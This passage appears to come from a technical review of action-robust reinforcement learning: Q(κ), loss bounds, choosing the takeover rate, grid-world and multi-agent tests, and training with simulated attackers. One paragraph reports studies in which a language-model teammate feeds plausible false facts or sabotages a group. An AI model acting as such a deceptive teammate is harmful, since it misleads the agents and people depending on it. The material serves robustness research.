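Take the best policy for the ordinary problem and let an attacker take over with probability κ at each step. One takeover lowers the return that the agent can still expect by at most G, since G assumes perfect play afterwards. Counting later takeovers less because of the discount, the expected number is κ(1 + γ + γ² + …) = κ/(1 − γ). The worst attacker therefore costs the ordinary policy at most κG/(1 − γ). The robust policy does at least as well against its own worst attacker, because no policy does better in that situation. It does at least as well again when nobody attacks, since an attacker could always have copied the agent's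 actions. In the ordinary problem, therefore,

loss of the robust policy ≤ κG/(1 − γ)

With γ = 0.9, κ = 0.01 and G = 60, the loss is at most 6. The argument also shows that the loss from protection is never more than the damage the worst attacker would do to the unprotected policy. This limit is more intuitive, and it holds without a discount as long as the values are finite. At κ = 0.1 in the fork, that damage is 9.9 and the loss is 1. Just above the switching point, the damage is 1.02 and the loss is still 1, so the limit can be almost exact.

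Shani and colleagues prove the corresponding bound for a faulty controller that never changes how it acts. They replace G with L, the most the agent can lose if the fault chooses once and the agent then plays perfectly. On the edge square, with one right action and one wrong one, a random fault loses half of 99 on average, so L is 49.5. Their bound is much tighter than a general bound that uses only the size of the rewards. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, γ is 0.99 and the fault acts on 1% of steps, the general bound allows a loss of 100, the most the agent could ever earn, while theirs allows a loss of 2 if L is 2.

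They also use an example with one state and two actions to show that their bound can't be improved in general. But they measure the return while the fault is still active, and the whole loss in that example comes from the fault's actions, so the agent would lose nothing if the fault never acted.

The bound also includes a term for errors in the learned values. If these are off by up to δ, the policy can lose another 2(1 − ρ)γδ/(1 − γ), where ρ is the fault's share of control. This term shrinks as ρ grows, but only because the agent's mistakes matter less when it is in control less often. With γ = 0.9, δ = 1 and ρ = 0.1, the term is 16.2, compared with 18 for an agent that is always in control.

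For machines that run for years, average reward per step can be a better measure than a discounted sum. Yang, Chen and Chi (2026), in *Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes*, study disturbances that shift next-state probabilities by up to σ in total. They prove that the best worst-case average is at most σH₀ below the best ordinary average, where H₀ measures how much an agent's starting state affects the reward it collects before settling into its long-run average. If σH₀ is smaller than the error the designer will accept, solving the ordinary problem is enough. Likewise, if κG/(1 − γ) is negligible, an attacker who takes over actions can do only negligible damage to an ordinary policy, and the designer can use plain Q-learning.

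### When protection costs nothing

If the fork also had a second two-step route, where a wrong action gave a reward of −5 instead of −100, both short routes would be worth −2 without attacks, and Q-learning would not favor either. Under Q(κ), the new route would be worth −2 − 4κ and the edge −2 − 99κ. For any κ above zero, the agent would therefore choose the new route, which is safer and gives the same return when no attack comes.

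In every finite problem with a discount factor below 1, there is a range of small κ for which protection is free in this way. Let g be the smallest difference above zero between the best action in a state and another action there, again under the ordinary optimal values. A policy that takes an inferior action in some state loses at least g from that state onwards. But the robust policy can't lose more than κG/(1 − γ) from any state. If

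κ < g(1 − γ)/G

it therefore never takes an inferior action. All that is left for the method to decide is which of the equally good policies to use, and it chooses the one that does best under attack.

With g = 1, G = 60 and γ = 0.9, protection doesn't lower the agent's return when no attack comes, as long as κ is below about 0.0017. The true limit is often higher, because the proof assumes that every takeover does the maximum damage. In one of Klima and colleagues' grids, κ = 0.001 moved the path away from the hazards without making it longer.

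A value of κ that loses no reward when no attack comes can still give little protection. In the original fork, without the extra route, an agent with κ = 0.005 takes the edge, just as it would under Q-learning, so it loses no reward by comparison but is no safer.

### When κ is wrong

Suppose the designer of the original fork sets κ to 0.1 but the true rate is 0.005. The agent takes the detour, which is worth −3.01 at the true rate, instead of the edge, which is worth −2.50, so its expected return is about 0.5 lower. If the designer sets κ to 0.005 but the true rate is 0.1, the agent takes the edge for −11.9 instead of the detour for −3.22, and its expected return is about 8.7 lower. An error that doesn't cross the switching point, such as setting κ to 0.1 when the true rate is 0.02, doesn't lower the return.

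An agent that is too cautious wastes at most one step here, but one that is not cautious enough risks losing 100. The designer should therefore choose the detour even if a high rate is unlikely. For example, if the true rate is either 0.005 or 0.1, the detour is better once the chance of the higher rate exceeds 5.6%.

The asymmetry reverses if the safe option gives up a lot of reward. Suppose the detour takes 12 steps instead of three, which makes it worth −1 − 11/(1 − κ) and moves the switching point to about 0.116. An agent that learned with κ = 0.15 takes this detour and loses about 9.6 if the true rate is 0.005. An agent that learned with κ = 0.005 loses only about 2.9 if the true rate is 0.15. A designer who raises κ as a precaution is therefore assuming that the safe option gives up little reward.

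A policy's robust value at κ = 0.1 is also guaranteed at every lower rate. The designer can calculate a finished policy's guarantee at other rates too. At κ = 0.2, the three-step detour still guarantees −3.5, while the edge guarantees only −21.8. An agent that learned with κ = 0.1 therefore keeps most of its protection if attacks are twice as frequent as expected.

The guarantee calculated for a policy learned from limited experience could be wrong. The algorithm of Liu and colleagues keeps an upper and a lower estimate of the robust value throughout learning. With high probability, the policy's true guarantee is above the lower estimate and the best possible guarantee is below the upper estimate, so further learning could improve the guarantee by at most the difference between them.

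The guarantee never gets worse as κ falls, but the actual return can. Shani and colleagues give an example with a fault that always picks the same action. The agent can go to a safe state worth 0.8 or a risky one worth 1 minus the fault's share of control. An agent that plans for a share of 0.25 rightly chooses the safe state and expects a return of 0.7875, before discounting. It earns 0.8 if the fault never occurs and 0.81 if the fault's share is 0.1. Both returns are higher than planned, but the agent earns more with the occasional fault because the safe choice is now too cautious, and the fault sometimes sends it to the risky state, which is worth 0.9 at that share.

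### When κ is close to 1

In the fork, the agent returns to the edge when κ exceeds about 0.98. At that level, an attacker will almost certainly push it over the drop, for a total penalty of about 100. The detour is worse, because the attacker would hold the agent in place there for so long that the penalty of 1 per step would add up to more than that. The agent walks safely along the edge in two steps if no attack comes, but it has less protection against an attack than an agent that learned with κ = 0.1.

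This reversal depends on there being no discounting. With γ = 0.9, the penalty for being stuck forever is only 10, while the penalty for a certain fall is 91 measured from the fork, so the agent keeps to the detour. The reversal also disappears if the agent can give up. If stopping at the fork carries a penalty of 10, the agent stops whenever κ is above about 0.78. It then never reaches the goal, and if nobody attacks, its return is 8 lower than on the edge route.

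Agents in larger problems also give up on reaching the goal. Shani and colleagues divide a cliff grid with a barrier that has one narrow passage. The goal, worth 1, is on the far side, and there are tiny rewards near the start. When random actions replace the agent's choice on 30% of steps, the best policy is to stay on the near side.

Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, find the same behaviour on a grid where the disturbance acts on the agent's movements. The only positive reward is at the goal, and some squares end the episode with a reward of −1. When the set of possible disturbances is large, a standard robust method avoids the path to the goal. They also explain that if attacks make the goal unreachable, the agent no longer receives the rewards it needs to improve.

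At κ = 1, the agent never acts, so every policy has the same robust value. This is the extreme case of a general result proved by Grand-Clément. No policy can beat a worst-case optimal policy under every model, but another policy may match it under some models and beat it under the rest. Maximising the worst case doesn't rule out choosing the inferior policy. The Q-table still ranks the actions at κ = 1, but on the assumption that the agent controls one last step and the attacker controls every step after it.

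### The whole trade-off

A designer who trains one agent with one κ sees one compromise between ordinary return and protection. Xu and Mannor (2007), in *The Robustness-Performance Tradeoff in Markov Decision Processes*, instead calculate all the efficient compromises and let the designer choose. They give each policy two scores: its return under the designer's best guess at the model, and its return under the worst model in an uncertainty set. They then maximise

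λ × ordinary return + (1 − λ) × worst-case return

When only the rewards are uncertain, their method finds the best policies for every λ from 0 to 1 in a single procedure. They apply it to a machine that wears out. At each stage the operator can replace the machine at a known cost or keep running it at an uncertain cost that rises with wear. The policy that minimizes expected cost averages 16.79, with a worst case of 29.28. The most cautious policy averages 18.76, with a worst case of 25.68. Full protection raises the expected cost and lowers the worst case by about 12% each, and the designer can choose any of the efficient policies in between.

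If the transition probabilities are uncertain, the best policy may have to depend on how the agent reached its present state. In Xu and Mannor's example, the agent reaches a state where a safe action gives a reward of 5, and a risky one gives 8 under the expected model and 4 under the worst one. λ is 0.5, so the scores under the two models count equally. The risky action is better if the agent's path leads to this state under both models, because 8 + 4 is more than 5 + 5. If the path leads there only under the worst model, the choice doesn't affect the score under the expected model, so the safe action is better, with 5 against 4.

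Q(κ) doesn't have this problem because it assumes that control is assigned at random again at every step, so the agent's past contains no evidence about who is in control now. Xu and Mannor's λ instead weighs a complete run under the expected model against one under the worst model, so the past contains evidence about which run the agent is in.

When takeovers are rare, though, κ and λ have almost the same effect. Suppose that "worst case" in the fork means an attacker with a takeover probability of 0.1. The edge then scores −2 without attacks and −11.9 with them, and the detour scores −3 and −3.22. The weighted sum favours the detour once the worst case has a weight above 0.103. Multiplying that weight by the takeover probability gives 0.0103, the κ at which Q(κ) switches. The results match because a policy's robust value falls almost in a straight line while κ is small, so a weight of w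 on attacks at rate 0.1 has nearly the same effect as κ = 0.1w. A designer can therefore use κ to express priorities even without a good estimate of the attack rate. To draw the trade-off curve for Q(κ), the designer would train a table for each of several values of κ and calculate what each policy earns with and without attacks.

### Choosing a value

Maintenance records are the obvious source for fault rates. The designer has to convert these rates into a probability per step, which depends on how often the controller acts. A fault that spoils one decision an hour gives κ = 1/60 for a controller that acts every minute, but 1/3,600 for one that acts every second.

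If no faults occurred in n independent steps, the designer can say with 95% confidence that the fault rate is below about 3/n. In the fork, the designer only needs to know whether the rate is above or below 0.0103, so about 290 steps without a fault are enough to justify the edge route at that confidence. Finding out whether the rate is 0.001 or 0.0001 would take far more data and wouldn't change the decision.

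If the fault rate varies between states, Shani and colleagues' bound depends on the largest product of a state's fault rate and the loss from a faulty action there. An error in estimating the rate therefore matters most where a faulty action causes the largest loss. In an open part of a grid, the designer's estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten without much effect.

Records are a weaker guide to attackers, because nobody may have attacked the system yet, or a successful intruder may have gone unnoticed. Klima and colleagues call robustness a target that the designer chooses, and in their experiments they describe κ as setting how safely the agent should act. This makes the choice of κ easier to justify, because the designer no longer has to predict how often someone will attack, but still has to decide how much protection is enough.

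*A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* offers one way to do so.

That paper, from 2026, maximises the ordinary return but limits how far an attack may reduce it, for example by at most 10%. In the fork, an attacker with a takeover probability of 0.1 lowers the edge route's return by 9.9, nearly five times the size of its ordinary return of −2. The same attacker lowers the detour's return of −3 by 0.22, or about 7%, so only the detour meets the limit. An attacker with a takeover probability of 0.002 lowers the edge route's return by 0.198, just under 10%, so the edge route also meets the limit and becomes the better choice.

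However, a percentage limit depends on where the reward scale has its zero. Adding a fixed bonus of 200 to every episode would make neither route safer, but the edge's loss of 9.9 would then be 5% of a return of 198 and would meet the limit. A limit in units of reward avoids this. The designer can also limit how much protection may reduce the return when nobody attacks, and solve the earlier bound for κ. With γ = 0.9 and G = 60, a κ of at most 0.005 guarantees a reduction of no more than 3.

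A third possibility is to learn κ during operation by counting takeovers, if the agent can tell when another controller has replaced its action. If it starts as though it had already seen two takeovers in 100 steps, its estimate is 0.02 and it takes the detour. After 94 more steps without a takeover, the estimate falls below about 0.0103 and the agent switches to the edge. If the estimate converges to the true rate, the Q-values converge to the robust values for that rate, by the same lemma that covers a κ shrinking to zero. This works for a fault such as a loose contact, but an intruder can exploit it by not attacking until the agent has moved to the edge.

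Other methods adjust the strength of a simulated attacker during training. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Adversarial Perturbations in Action Space* (2024) does this because it is hard to choose one fixed strength that gives both good average performance and robustness. It weakens the attack when the adversary's action is close to the agent's own. Tessler and colleagues kept the strength fixed and chose it by trial on one simulated robot.

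Schott and colleagues adjust the strength separately in each state, so that a share α of the gap between the undisturbed and the worst-case return always remains achievable. Their agent switches to a safer action roughly when the gain in the worst case is more than α/(1 − α) times the loss in the ordinary case. This is Xu and Mannor's weighted sum with α in place of λ. In the fork, with attacks at rate 0.1 as the worst case, the gain is 8.68 and the loss is 1, so the agent takes the detour if α is below about 0.897. On the grid where the standard robust method avoided the goal, an agent with α = 0.3 reached it.

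But an attack strength that suits training is not an estimate of how often attacks happen. Schott and colleagues give the example of a narrow bridge. If another route is almost as good, the agent learns to avoid the bridge under strong attacks. If it has to cross, the attacks there must be weak enough for it to succeed, or it learns nothing. Shani and colleagues did something similar at the passage in their barrier, where they cut the rate of random actions from 30% to 10%. Their agent then did better, and its values were still correct, because the random actions were its own exploration and had become rarer. A designer who lowers κ on a bridge only so that the agent will cross cannot make the attacker strike less often there. The agent will cross, but its robust value will be higher than the return it can guarantee.

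## How well did the method protect agents in grid-world tests?

Agents that learned with the mixture target usually collected more reward under attack than Q-learning and SARSA agents. Expected SARSA agents came closer, and often did about as well on the cliff grid. All the evidence from 2018 and 2019 comes from grids of at most 100 squares.

### Learning on the cliff

In 2019, Klima and colleagues repeated an older comparison of SARSA, Q-learning and Expected SARSA on the cliff grid and added their own two methods. They tested each method without disturbance, with a random action replacing the agent's on 10% of steps, and with an attacker choosing the action with the lowest Q-value on 10% of steps. κ and the exploration rate were both 0.1. They measured each method's average return over the first 100 episodes, which shows how fast it learns, and over 100,000 episodes, which mostly shows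 what it has learned by the end.

Over the first 100 episodes, Q(κ) and Expected SARSA(κ) did better than the three standard methods, especially under attack. A likely reason is that their targets give more weight to a fall. Once the table contains an entry of about −100 for stepping off the edge, Q(κ) lowers the value of that square by about 10. Expected SARSA gives the entry a weight of only 0.025, which lowers the value by 2.5, and Q-learning ignores it. An agent using Q(κ) therefore learns to keep away from the edge after fewer falls.

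Over 100,000 episodes, the two new methods beat Q-learning and SARSA, but the results showed only that they did at least as well as Expected SARSA. Without attacks, they had little room to improve on it. The agents still explored on 10% of steps while Klima and colleagues measured their returns. Expected SARSA's target accounts for this exploration, so it learns the best route for an agent that explores this often. The same is true when the environment causes random actions, because the values Expected SARSA learns include their effects.

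The runs with attacks are harder to interpret, because Klima and colleagues don't specify which action the learner recorded when the attacker took over. If it recorded the intended action, the attack would have looked like a random outcome of that action. Even plain Q-learning would then have learned about attacks, and Q(κ) would have counted them twice, once in its experience and once in its target. If the learner recorded the action that took effect, the targets of Q-learning and Expected SARSA would have left attacks out, but SARSA would still have learned about them, because its target uses the action actually taken next.

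### Training in peace, testing under attack

In a second experiment, Klima and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping the attacker out of training. They trained each method for 100,000 episodes, with learning and exploration rates of 0.1. They then tested it for 50,000 episodes in which an attacker took over at each step with a probability between 0.001 and 0.2. They repeated this ten times, setting κ to the true probability of an attack each time.

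On the cliff grid, the new methods compared well with the others overall, but Expected SARSA or SARSA did about equally well at some attack rates. Klima and colleagues attribute this to the grid, which has few safe routes that are also short. A rough calculation supports this explanation. The three sensible routes take 13 moves along the edge, 15 moves one row higher, or 17 moves along the top. Against the worst attacker, the edge is best if takeovers are rarer than about one step in 500. The middle route is best between that rate and about one step in 20, and the top route is best at higher rates.

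An Expected SARSA agent with ε = 0.1 should learn the middle route, whatever the attack rate in the test. This happens to be the right choice at attack rates of 0.005, 0.01 and 0.025, so Q(κ) can only match it there. At 0.001, Q(κ) can take the route along the edge and save about one point per episode. Q(κ) has a clear advantage only at 0.1 and 0.2, where the agent should walk along the top. Expected SARSA did well on this grid partly because its exploration rate suits a wide range of attack rates.

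SARSA learned different routes at different learning rates, its results varied widely between runs, and it sometimes did not converge. In an appendix to their October 2018 paper, Klima and colleagues attribute this mainly to the fixed exploration rate and SARSA's noisy targets. The noise is worse than usual on these grids because the penalty for a single exploratory slip can be a hundred or a thousand times that for an ordinary move. A comparison with SARSA therefore partly measures how badly noise affects SARSA, so Expected SARSA is the more informative baseline.

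Klima and colleagues also tested what happens when κ doesn't match the actual attack probability. In the 2019 version, they trained agents with κ = 0.1 and then attacked them with probabilities from 0.025 to 0.2. The new methods did about as well as SARSA on the cliff and beat every baseline in a second grid world, which had puddles instead of a cliff and two agents instead of one. But the lowest attack probability tested was still a quarter of what the agents expected, and overcaution hurts an agent most when attacks are very rare.

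### Two agents steering one robot

Klima and colleagues first used the method in puddle worlds. In their first workshop paper, two agents steer one robot across a ten-by-ten grid, from the top left corner to the bottom right. One agent decides whether the robot moves right, and the other decides whether it moves down. If both choose to move, the robot goes diagonally. Each move gives a reward of −1, and entering a puddle gives −1,000 and ends the episode.

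An attacker can seize only one agent at a time, with probability κ/2 for each, so it controls only half of the robot's move. For example, it can turn a diagonal move into a move right or down, but it can't make the robot stand still.

The October 2018 paper uses a six-by-six grid with more options. One agent can stay, move up or move down, and the other can stay, move left, move right or jump two squares to the right. Klima and colleagues used the same twelve joint moves in 2019 but reduced the penalty for a puddle to 100.

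If the two agents can communicate, they share one table with a Q-value for every pair of actions. When one agent is attacked, the other still controls its own actions, so the value of the state depends on what the healthy agent does. The 2018 and 2019 formulas treat this dependence differently.

In 2018, the healthy agent carries on with its plan. Let a₁* and a₂* be the pair of actions with the highest Q-value. Then

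V(s) = (1 − κ) Q(s, a₁*, a₂*) + (κ/2) min over a₁ of Q(s, a₁, a₂*) + (κ/2) min over a₂ of Q(s, a₁*, a₂)

In 2019, the healthy agent can choose again:

V(s) = (1 − κ) max Q(s, a₁, a₂) + (κ/2) min over a₁ of [max over a₂ of Q(s, a₁, a₂)] + (κ/2) min over a₂ of [max over a₁ of Q(s, a₁, a₂)]

Suppose two agents are carrying a table around a pillar, and each can go left or right. The outcome is worth 0 if they choose the same side and −10 if they choose different sides. They plan to go left, but an attacker makes the first agent go right. Under the 2018 formula, the second agent still goes left, so the outcome is −10. Under the 2019 formula, the second agent sees the change and also goes right, so the outcome is 0. With κ = 0.1, the state is therefore worth −1 under the 2018 formula and 0 under the 2019 formula.

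The 2019 formula therefore contradicts the paper's footnote about an attacker who moves last. For such an attacker, the terms would be "max over a₂ of [min over a₁]", which is −10 at the pillar. Klima repeats both in his thesis.

The two-agent version of Expected SARSA(κ) in the 2019 paper does fit the footnote, because the attacker minimises value against the healthy agent's own policy and the healthy agent doesn't react. As a result, the two methods no longer agree when exploration goes to zero, although they do for a single agent. At the pillar, an attack brings a penalty of 10 in one method and none in the other.

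### What the attacker can see

If both agents send their commands at the same time, neither can respond to a takeover of the other, so the 2019 formula is too optimistic. The formula suits a machine in which the healthy agent receives a warning in time to change its own command.

A third possibility is an attacker who must act without seeing the plan. Sun and Wang (2026), in *Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks*, study teams in which some members are secretly and permanently compromised and can overwrite their own part of each joint action. They prove that the team can do just as well without randomising if the attackers see the planned action first, but may need to randomise if they don't. At the pillar, the agents could toss a shared coin and both go left or both go right. An attacker who doesn't know the result sends its victim to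 the wrong side only half the time, so the team loses 5 per attack on average. The loss from the same attack is therefore 0, 5 or 10, depending on what the attacker and the agents each know.

The 2018 formula fits an attacker who sees the plan, but it shares another weakness with the 2019 formula. When there is only one agent, an attacker replaces the whole action, so the agent's plan for that step makes no difference during a takeover. With two agents, the one that isn't attacked still carries out its part of the plan, so they should choose a plan that is still acceptable if one of them fails. Instead, they choose the pair of actions with the highest Q-value, which assumes that both actions take effect. For example, a diagonal move past a puddle looks safe in the Q-table, but an attacker who stops one agent can turn it into a move into the water.

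Suppose one plan is worth 0 but falls to −100 if an attacker changes either half, and another is worth −1 and never falls below −2. With κ = 0.1, the first plan is worth −10 and the second −1.1. The agents choose the first plan anyway, because 0 is more than −1. To repair this, the learner can first work out a score for each plan,

(1 − κ) Q(s, a₁, a₂) + (κ/2) min over b of Q(s, b, a₂) + (κ/2) min over b of Q(s, a₁, b)

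and then have the agents carry out the plan with the highest score, which also becomes V(s).

The repair also helps with convergence. Under the 2018 formula, raising the learner's estimate for the second plan from −1 to 0.1 makes the agents switch to that plan, and the state's value jumps from −10 to about −0.1. The value changes by nearly 10 when one estimate changes by 1.1, so the formula is not a non-expansion. Klima and colleagues may have changed it for this reason, since nested minima and maxima are non-expansions. Their convergence proof doesn't really cover the two-agent Expected SARSA(κ), whose value can jump in the same way. The highest score can't jump like this, because the learner computes a fixed-weight average for each plan before taking the maximum.

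### Longer paths around the puddles

In both puddle worlds of 2018, the path grew longer as κ rose. The lengths below apparently count squares, including the starting square.

| κ | Path on the 10 × 10 grid | Path on the 6 × 6 grid |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (Q-learning) | 10 | 6 |
| 0.001 | not reported | 6 |
| 0.01 | 13 | 6 |
| 0.1 | 15 | 8 |
| 0.3 | 16 | not reported |

On the smaller grid, the path at κ = 0.001 was already safer than Q-learning's and just as short. On the larger grid, where agents can never move left or up, Klima and colleagues noticed that the agents kept clear of puddles ahead of them but walked close to puddles they had already passed, since no attacker could push them back into those. The caution that Q(κ) learned therefore depended on what an attacker could do, rather than being a general avoidance of puddles.

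On the larger grid, each method had 50,000 training episodes and another 50,000 test episodes under attack, and results were averaged over 100 runs. With κ set to the true attack rate, Q(κ) got the most reward at rates from 0.001 to 0.9, and Expected SARSA(κ) also beat all the standard methods. At a rate of 0.001, Q(κ) stepped into puddles more often than some of the other methods, but still got more reward because it didn't waste moves on long detours.

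But Q(κ) learned slowly there. When Klima and colleagues stopped training after 1,000 to 10,000 episodes, Q-learning and Q(κ) lagged behind the three methods that learn about their own exploratory policy. In the 2019 cliff test, Q(κ) was ahead early on, but that test recorded the reward an agent collected while learning, whereas the other attacked the agent after its learning had stopped.

The tests with a fixed κ show more clearly than the 2019 test how far κ can be from the actual attack rate before Q(κ) loses its advantage. On both grids, with communication, Q(κ) trained with κ = 0.01 beat the standard methods at attack rates up to 0.05, five times the rate it assumed. With κ = 0.1, it beat them at rates of 0.1 and 0.2 but not at lower rates, so training for frequent attacks removed the advantage when attacks were rare.

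In the October 2018 paper, Klima and colleagues also tried agents that can't communicate. Each agent keeps its own table and watches what its partner does. It assumes that the partner will repeat its most frequent past action, â₂, and considers only attacks on itself:

V(s) = (1 − κ/2) max over a₁ of Q(s, a₁, â₂) + (κ/2) min over a₁ of Q(s, a₁, â₂)

Each agent thus prepares only for attacks on itself, which are half of the total. Without a shared table, it can't tell what an attacker would make its partner do. At the pillar, with κ = 0.1, each agent would expect to lose 0.5, but the true expected loss is 1.

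Q(κ) did much better than Q-learning when κ matched the attack rate. SARSA often failed to reach the goal at all, and even the best quarter of its runs fell well short of the new methods. The new methods did about as well as Expected SARSA with κ fixed at 0.01, and Expected SARSA(κ) beat all the standard methods with κ fixed at 0.1.

### How much the tests prove

Agents became more cautious as κ rose, without having experienced an attack, and their caution helped them when attacks came. These results are good evidence that the method does what the theory predicts, but weaker evidence that it would protect a real machine.

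The tests used the same attacker that the mixture target assumes. It chose the action with the lowest Q-value, took over independently at each step and, in most tests, attacked exactly as often as the agent expected. Klima and colleagues varied the attack rate but not the attacker's aim, knowledge or persistence. The tests therefore can't show how an agent trained against this attacker would cope with one that has a different aim, such as theft, or one that keeps control for ten steps in a row.

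The tests also used weak competitors. Q-learning, SARSA and Expected SARSA are not designed to handle attacks, and the papers include no comparison with minimax-Q, Heger's method or any other robust learner. In a later test on the cliff, the algorithm of Liu and colleagues converged faster than the 2019 method. In most tests, Q(κ) also had an advantage over its rivals because Klima and colleagues set it to the true attack rate but left Expected SARSA at ε = 0.1. A fairer rival would be a learner that allows for random faults at an adjustable rate. On the cliff, random faults on 40% of steps push the agent down as often as an attacker on 10% of steps, so such a learner might do nearly as well as Q(κ), though nobody seems to have tested this.

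Larger experiments suggest that success against one kind of disturbance may not predict success against another. In *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2025) ran more than 82,000 experiments with simulated robot hands, drone swarms, traffic lights and power networks. Their action faults have the same form as a takeover, in that a random policy, a greedy attacker or a trained attacker has a fixed probability of replacing an agent's own policy. They found that a team that copes when all its members' actions are disturbed may still fail when one member receives false observations.

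Li and colleagues also found that settings such as the learning rate or the size of the neural network explained more of the results than the choice of algorithm in 9 of 18 tasks. Better settings alone improved robustness by about 35% on average. A small difference between two methods at a single setting, like some of those on the cliff, may therefore be weak evidence that one is better.

### Later work on faulty teammates

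The closest successor to the two-agent experiments is MARTA, a training method from *Learning Robust Multi-Agent Policies via Selective Adversarial Fault Induction* (Mguni, Sun and colleagues, 2025). As in the puddle world, at most one agent loses control at a time, to either a random or a worst-case policy. But in MARTA, the faults actually happen during training. An extra learner, the Switcher, chooses when to cause a fault and in which agent. It receives a penalty each time, so it learns to cause faults only where they do the most damage. On a road network, it caused them mostly at intersections and at the points where vehicles enter and leave.

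Mguni and colleagues added MARTA to QMIX, a standard method for training cooperative teams, and tested both versions with faulty members. The final return rose by 11% in the traffic task, 45% in a foraging task and 115% in a small battle from the computer game StarCraft. In a larger StarCraft battle it rose by only 9%, perhaps because a bigger team can more easily do without one member. Choosing when to cause faults also worked much better than causing them at random.

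Unlike Klima and colleagues, they compared their method with other robust ones. It performed about as well as one of these, EIR, when the same agent always failed, and better when any agent could fail at any moment. But each result is an average over only three runs, and they report the best version of each team found during training, which tends to inflate the scores. They didn't test the mixture target.

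*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-UAV Data Harvesting Under Variable Team Sizes* (2026) describes teams of data-collecting drones that can lose members in mid-flight. Training with teams of different sizes was enough to keep the remaining drones working well, and there was no evidence that more failures during training consistently helped. Losing a drone is an easier problem than having an attacker control one, because the other drones only have to do its work and not guard against it.

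Teams of language models have similar trouble with unfamiliar faults. In *Beyond Perfect Teammates*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave a model tasks that it could solve only by asking teammates for facts. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 98.7% of the tasks when all its teammates were reliable, and 97.4% when one ignored the first request. When that teammate instead gave plausible facts about the wrong place or month, GPT-5.6 Sol solved only 45.8%, while Claude Opus 5 solved 90.7%. A hostile member may do less harm if the group decides together. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026), a saboteur hardly affected a team's ranking of survival equipment, probably because discussion diluted its opinion. The two agents steering a robot lack this protection because the attacker's half of each move takes effect immediately.

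## Can attacks really be left out of training?

An agent can learn with the mixture target without ever facing an attacker, but it must try the actions an attacker would choose. Until it has tried them, the lowest entry in a row of its Q-table is partly a guess. The grid-world agents of 2018 and 2019 usually had tens of thousands of episodes to encounter every hazard, so this problem hardly shows in their results. It matters more in larger tasks, and most when a neural network replaces the table.

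### Harmful actions the agent has rarely tried

In the earlier example, a state has three actions worth 10, 6 and −50. With κ = 0.1, Q(κ) should give this state a value of 4. Suppose the agent has already learned the first two values and is learning the third with a learning rate of 0.1. If it explores on 10% of steps, it tries the harmful action about once in 30 visits.

| Starting value of harmful action | Times tried | Visits to the state | Learned value of harmful action | Value of the state |
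|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9.0 |
| 0 | 1 | 30 | −5 | 8.5 |
| 0 | 5 | 150 | −20.5 | 7.0 |
| 0 | 22 | 660 | −45.1 | 4.5 |
| −100 | 0 | 0 | −100 | −1.0 |
| −100 | 5 | 150 | −79.5 | 1.0 |
| −100 | 22 | 660 | −54.9 | 3.5 |

With a starting value of zero, the agent underestimates the danger for hundreds of visits, but it keeps going back to the state, where its exploratory moves slowly correct the entry. With −100, it is too cautious for just as many visits, and this can last longer in practice because the agent avoids the state and has few chances to correct the error.

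Every return in the cliff task is negative, so a starting value of zero makes an untried action look better than any the agent has tried. The agent therefore steps off the edge even when it isn't exploring. After one or two falls, it takes that step only when it explores. Two falls lower the step's estimated value only to about −20, but the correct value near the goal is −113.

Random rewards or transitions cause a different error. Suppose three actions are each worth −50, but the agent's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 10. The lowest estimate is then about −58.5 on average, because the minimum tends to select the estimate with the most negative error. The agent tries bad actions least often, so their estimates are the noisiest. With κ = 0.1, however, this error lowers the state's value by only 0.85, and it makes the agent more cautious.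 A harmful action that the agent has never tried is a more serious problem, since it raised the value by 5 in the example above.

### Letting a simulated attacker choose

Liu and colleagues solve this problem by carrying out attacks during training. At each step, their algorithm, "action robust reinforcement learning with certificates" (ARRLC), takes the agent's preferred action with probability 1 − κ and the action that currently looks worst with probability κ. Training takes place in a simulator, so the attacks don't hurt anyone.

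ARRLC keeps an upper and a lower estimate of every Q-value. Rewards lie between 0 and 1 and an episode has H steps, so the remaining return at step h is at most H − h + 1. The upper estimates start at this maximum and the lower estimates at zero. The agent takes the action with the highest upper estimate, and the simulated attacker takes the one with the lowest lower estimate. An untried action could be the best or the worst in its state, so both tend to choose it.

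For example, suppose on the last step of an episode one action is worth between 0.7 and 0.9, another is worth between 0.4 and 0.6, and a third is untried, so its range is 0 to 1. The agent and the attacker both choose the third. After enough tries, its range might shrink to between 0 and 0.2. The agent then switches to the first action, but the attacker keeps choosing the third. With κ = 0.1, ARRLC still tries the harmful action on 10% of its visits to this step. An ε-greedy agent that explores equally often would try it on 3.3%, because it spreads its exploration over all three actions.

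After every episode, ARRLC works out the average reward and the frequency of each next state for every state-action pair. It then calculates the values backwards from the last step, adding a margin to the upper estimates and subtracting it from the lower ones. The margin is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of tries, so four times as many tries roughly halve it.

The number of episodes that ARRLC needs to find a policy within ε of the best robust value, with high probability, is of the order of

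S A H³ / ε²

where S is the number of states and A the number of actions, and logarithmic factors are left aside. Here ε stands for the permitted shortfall and not for exploration. Halving the shortfall takes four times as many episodes, and doubling the length of an episode takes eight times as many. The full bound has another term, S²AH³/ε, which is the larger of the two until ε drops below 1/S.

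Even in ordinary learning without attacks, which is the case κ = 0, no algorithm can improve on SAH³/ε² by more than logarithmic factors. Once ε is small, preparing for takeovers therefore needs no more data than ordinary learning, to within those factors. General methods for two-player games can also solve the takeover game, but the bounds Liu and colleagues cite for them are larger by a factor of A or H².

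The bound doesn't depend on κ either, even though a small κ makes ARRLC learn slowly about the actions the simulated attacker picks. If κ is 0.001, the attacker acts on only one step in a thousand, but an error in the value of such an action is also multiplied by 0.001 in the value of the state.

Liu and colleagues also give a model-free version, AR-UCBH, which is closer to Q(κ). It updates only the state-action pairs it has just visited, and it keeps its old policy if a new one wouldn't raise the lower estimate. Its bound is of the order of SAH⁵/ε², which is 10,000 times as large for episodes of 100 steps. The 2019 method has no such bound, only a proof that it converges eventually.

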